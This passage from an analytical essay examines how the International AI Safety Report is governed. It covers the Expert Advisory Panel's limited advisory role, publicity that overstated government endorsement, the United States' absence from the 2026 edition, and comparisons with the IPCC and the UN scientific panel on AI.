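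Ministers from the UK and from the host of the next summit have also written forewords to all three main editions. British and South Korean ministers wrote separate forewords in 2024, British and French ministers signed a joint one in January 2025, and British and Indian ministers wrote separately in 2026. These forewords are real government statements and are warm in tone, but they also contain political opinions that the writers could not have put in the text. In the joint foreword, the ministers said there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In 2026 India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for fair access to computing power and data. Vaishnaw also came closest to endorsing a finding, writing that risk management frameworks were "still immature". The other nominating governments have no foreword in any edition.

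### Descriptions that suggest more

Official publicity has described the Panel's role less carefully than the disclaimers have. The UK government's web page for Bengio's interim report describes the Panel as overseeing the work, while the disclaimer inside the report says the Chair "has overseen its development from beginning to end".

*Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government's press release for the same report, opens with "new research supported by over 30 nations". The number is slightly too high, since exactly 30 countries had nominated someone, according to the same release. "Supported" is fair if it means that these countries supported the project, but many readers will have taken it to mean that they supported the conclusions.

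The release also quotes five Panel members, all of them complimentary. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, called the report "a collaborative effort of 30 countries". Yi Zeng, China's nominee, was glad that his "major suggestions" had made it into the text at different levels, which suggests that Ireland's adviser was not the only one to have some effect. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, looked forward to Australia "elevating the voices and experience of First Nations peoples" in future editions. These comments are good evidence that the five advisers liked the report, but not that their governments did, although Fox sounds a little as if she is speaking for Australia when she describes what it will do next.

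Later publicity usually describes the Report as "backed by" the Panel. The phrase appears in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, which announced the October 2025 update, and in the 2026 launch release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. It could mean that the Panel agrees with the Report, or just that a panel advises the writers. Only the second meaning fits the rules, though most people would understand the phrase in the first sense.

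Some outside accounts overstate the role of the Panel and the bodies that nominated its members. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) called the January 2025 edition a UK government report with 100 experts from "33 countries and intergovernmental organizations", but 33 is the number of bodies that nominated a Panel member, and most of the experts were not on the Panel. Mila made a similar mistake when it described all 96 experts as nominees. The law firm Wiggin, in *International AI Safety Report published*, called the 2026 edition "the work of an international Expert Advisory Panel" and credited the Panel with its findings.

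These errors all make the text look more official than it is. Nominees of China, India, the UK and twenty-six other countries commented on the document. If their governments had jointly written a document on losing control of AI, it would have been a major diplomatic event. An accurate description takes only a sentence or two. For example, the Australian government's page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues states that independent experts wrote it, and separately names Australia's member of the Panel.

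### The United States drops out

The United States had a nominee from the beginning. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held the seat for the interim report and the January 2025 edition.

In February 2025 the US refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. The US nonetheless stayed on the Panel, and the UK government's July list included an American nominee, Abby Warren. In November the Second Key Update still referred to 30 countries.

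The February 2026 edition names 29 countries. The United States is the only country on the July list that is missing. The names follow the word "including", so the list could be incomplete, but Bengio and colleagues also give the total as 29 on Bengio's website.

Bengio told TIME that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and the US government appears to have given no official explanation.

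It is not obvious what there was to sign. The 2024 rules don't mention signatures, and neither members nor governments approve the text. "Sign" is also the magazine's paraphrase, so Bengio may have used another word. There are at least three possibilities:

- The secretariat asked each country for permission to list it as a nominating country, and the US refused.
- It asked the nominees themselves whether their names could appear, and the American one said no, with or without instructions from Washington.
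- It asked governments for some broader expression of support that was never published.

The first reading fits the visible facts best, because only the list changed in print. If it is right, the list means slightly more than it seems to, because the other 29 countries would have had a chance to take their names off a finished text and chosen not to. That still wouldn't show that they agreed with it, since a government might leave its name on out of politeness or because nobody senior read the draft. On the second reading, the list would show even less about governments.

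The closest official statement of the reason concerns a different body, the UN's own scientific panel on AI. On 12 February 2026, nine days after the Report came out, the UN General Assembly appointed that panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative asked for a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection". She called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" AI.

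The complaint about regulation might explain the American absence from the Report, though the Report doesn't recommend any regulation. The argument about the UN's mandate cannot explain it, because the UK commissioned the Report and the UN has only one advisory seat.

The timing is a little more informative. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the General Assembly set up its panel by consensus in August 2025, so no country had forced a vote by then. The US forced one six months later, and over roughly the same period it went from having a nominee on the Report's Panel to having none. It seems more likely that the US was withdrawing from international AI bodies in general than that it objected to a paragraph in a draft. But this is a guess based on a few dates, and the US may still have objected to the content.

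If the US did object to the content, its nominee could have asked for a differing view to be included, as Ireland's did in 2024. That would have kept the US on the list and explained the objection to readers. As a protest, leaving was more visible, but the US stated no reason for it.

### Two other designs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which inspired the Report's principles, has an approval procedure that the Report lacks. After the scientists write their assessment, government delegations approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

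Tony Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, while experts assess the evidence and write the text. Governments do something similar for the Report through their nominees but, unlike at the IPCC, they do not approve the final version.

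Unlike the Expert Advisory Panel, the UN's scientific panel on AI writes its own report, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Its members serve in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The International AI Safety Report's rules do not require members of its Panel to make this promise.

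| | The Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | A team that the Chair appoints | Experts | The 40 members |
| What do governments do? | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Help set the questions and review drafts | Appointed the members through the General Assembly |
| Who has the last word? | The Chair | Governments, on the summary for policymakers | The members |
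| How often do full reports appear? | About once a year | Every six to seven years | Once a year, as planned |

Some people have roles in more than one of these bodies. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on the Report's Panel in the July 2025 list, is also one of the UN panel's 40 members. He advises on the Report and can ask for a footnote, while he serves as an author for the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, who held the UN's seat in the same list, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026.

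In their report, the UN panel's members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably they meant "not unanimous") and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. This statement is looser than the IPCC's approved text, but it shows where the members stand, which the Report never does for its Panel. However, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the UN panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* for presenting a "smoothed" consensus without showing where its members disagreed. The Report is better in this respect, at least when someone uses its provision for differing views.

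Governments argued about these trade-offs when they designed the UN panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a way for governments to give administrative guidance, and more say over nominations. Countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Several of those countries have a nominee commenting on drafts of the Report. The positions are not quite inconsistent, because an adviser without a vote gives a government only a weak channel for influence.

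An earlier proposal, made by Pouget and colleagues in 2024, would have divided the work differently, into two tracks. As *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises it, the UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, accepting that this would be slow. Another organisation would rely on academics to assess extreme risks faster, and would feed its results into the UN's work.

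The 2026 edition of the Report, with its narrower scope, roughly resembles the second track. The first track turned out differently. The UN assigned its scientific work to independent experts, on a yearly schedule, and left discussion between governments to a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Is an advisory panel enough?

Speed is the most obvious argument for the Report's design. Bengio's team published the interim report six months after the UK commissioned it, whereas an IPCC cycle takes longer than chatbots like ChatGPT have existed. If governments spent years negotiating a summary of AI capabilities, it would be too outdated to be useful by the time it was published.

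This is a convincing argument against line-by-line approval, though approval is only part of what makes the IPCC slow. Oweke points out that long cycles also allow extensive review of drafts. The argument is less convincing as a case for having government nominees at all. The UN panel held a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings, and finished its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, with no government commenting as an adviser. If speed were all that mattered, the Expert Advisory Panel could be dropped. The better reason to keep it is that governments can raise problems before publication, as Ireland did, and have someone at home who knows the text.

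The design also gives no country a veto. When the US declined to sign, the Report still came out on time. If the procedure had required every government's agreement, American officials could have delayed the summary or bargained over its wording. Oweke notes that IPCC approvals have become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and there is little reason to think AI would be easier.

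Losing the United States matters. The United Nations cites estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A blander summary that Washington had approved might have influenced more decisions than a sharper one it ignored. That would be a strong argument for requiring government approval if approval reliably kept countries in, but a government that won't endorse a document it has no duty to agree with seems unlikely to have approved it line by line.

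The case against the advisory model is mainly that it does not commit governments to the Report's findings. A government that only nominated an adviser can dismiss a finding as the opinion of some academics, and could cite the Report's own disclaimer in support. It could not do so as easily if it had publicly approved the wording. The usual defence, that the Report makes no recommendations and so there is nothing to commit to, is only partly right, because governments can disagree about facts as well as policies. A minister who wants to avoid regulating AI may find it convenient to dispute whether a risk is real. IPCC-style approval makes that harder, although it does not oblige anyone to act.

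The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between unanimous approval and no approval, in which an advisory council would revise and approve the UN panel's report by a two-thirds vote. No single member could have blocked the text, and those who voted for it would have been on record. The UN did not adopt the proposal. Applying the same rule to the Report would turn its advisers into delegates, a role for which members like Hiroaki Kitano of Sony would be an awkward choice.

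The other serious objection is that so much depends on Bengio. He has the final say over the Report and co-chairs the UN panel it is supposed to complement, so a blind spot of his could affect both. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN report for giving frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and say this emphasis matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They name nobody and do not question anyone's integrity. But Bengio is the UN panel's best-known AI researcher, and the Report narrowed its scope in the same direction in 2026.

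In his defence, somebody has to settle disputes, and a named Chair is easier to hold responsible than a committee. He also shares the UN role with Ressa and 38 other authors, and he has appointed critics such as Arvind Narayanan to advise on the Report. These defences are reasonable, but they depend on him continuing to behave well, and outsiders can't check how he treats the comments he receives.

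Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback and explain how it handles minority positions. The Report's secretariat could do the same with the Panel's comments, anonymously if members prefer, without giving any government a vote. A published record might have shown whether the United States objected to the 2026 text or only to having its name on it.
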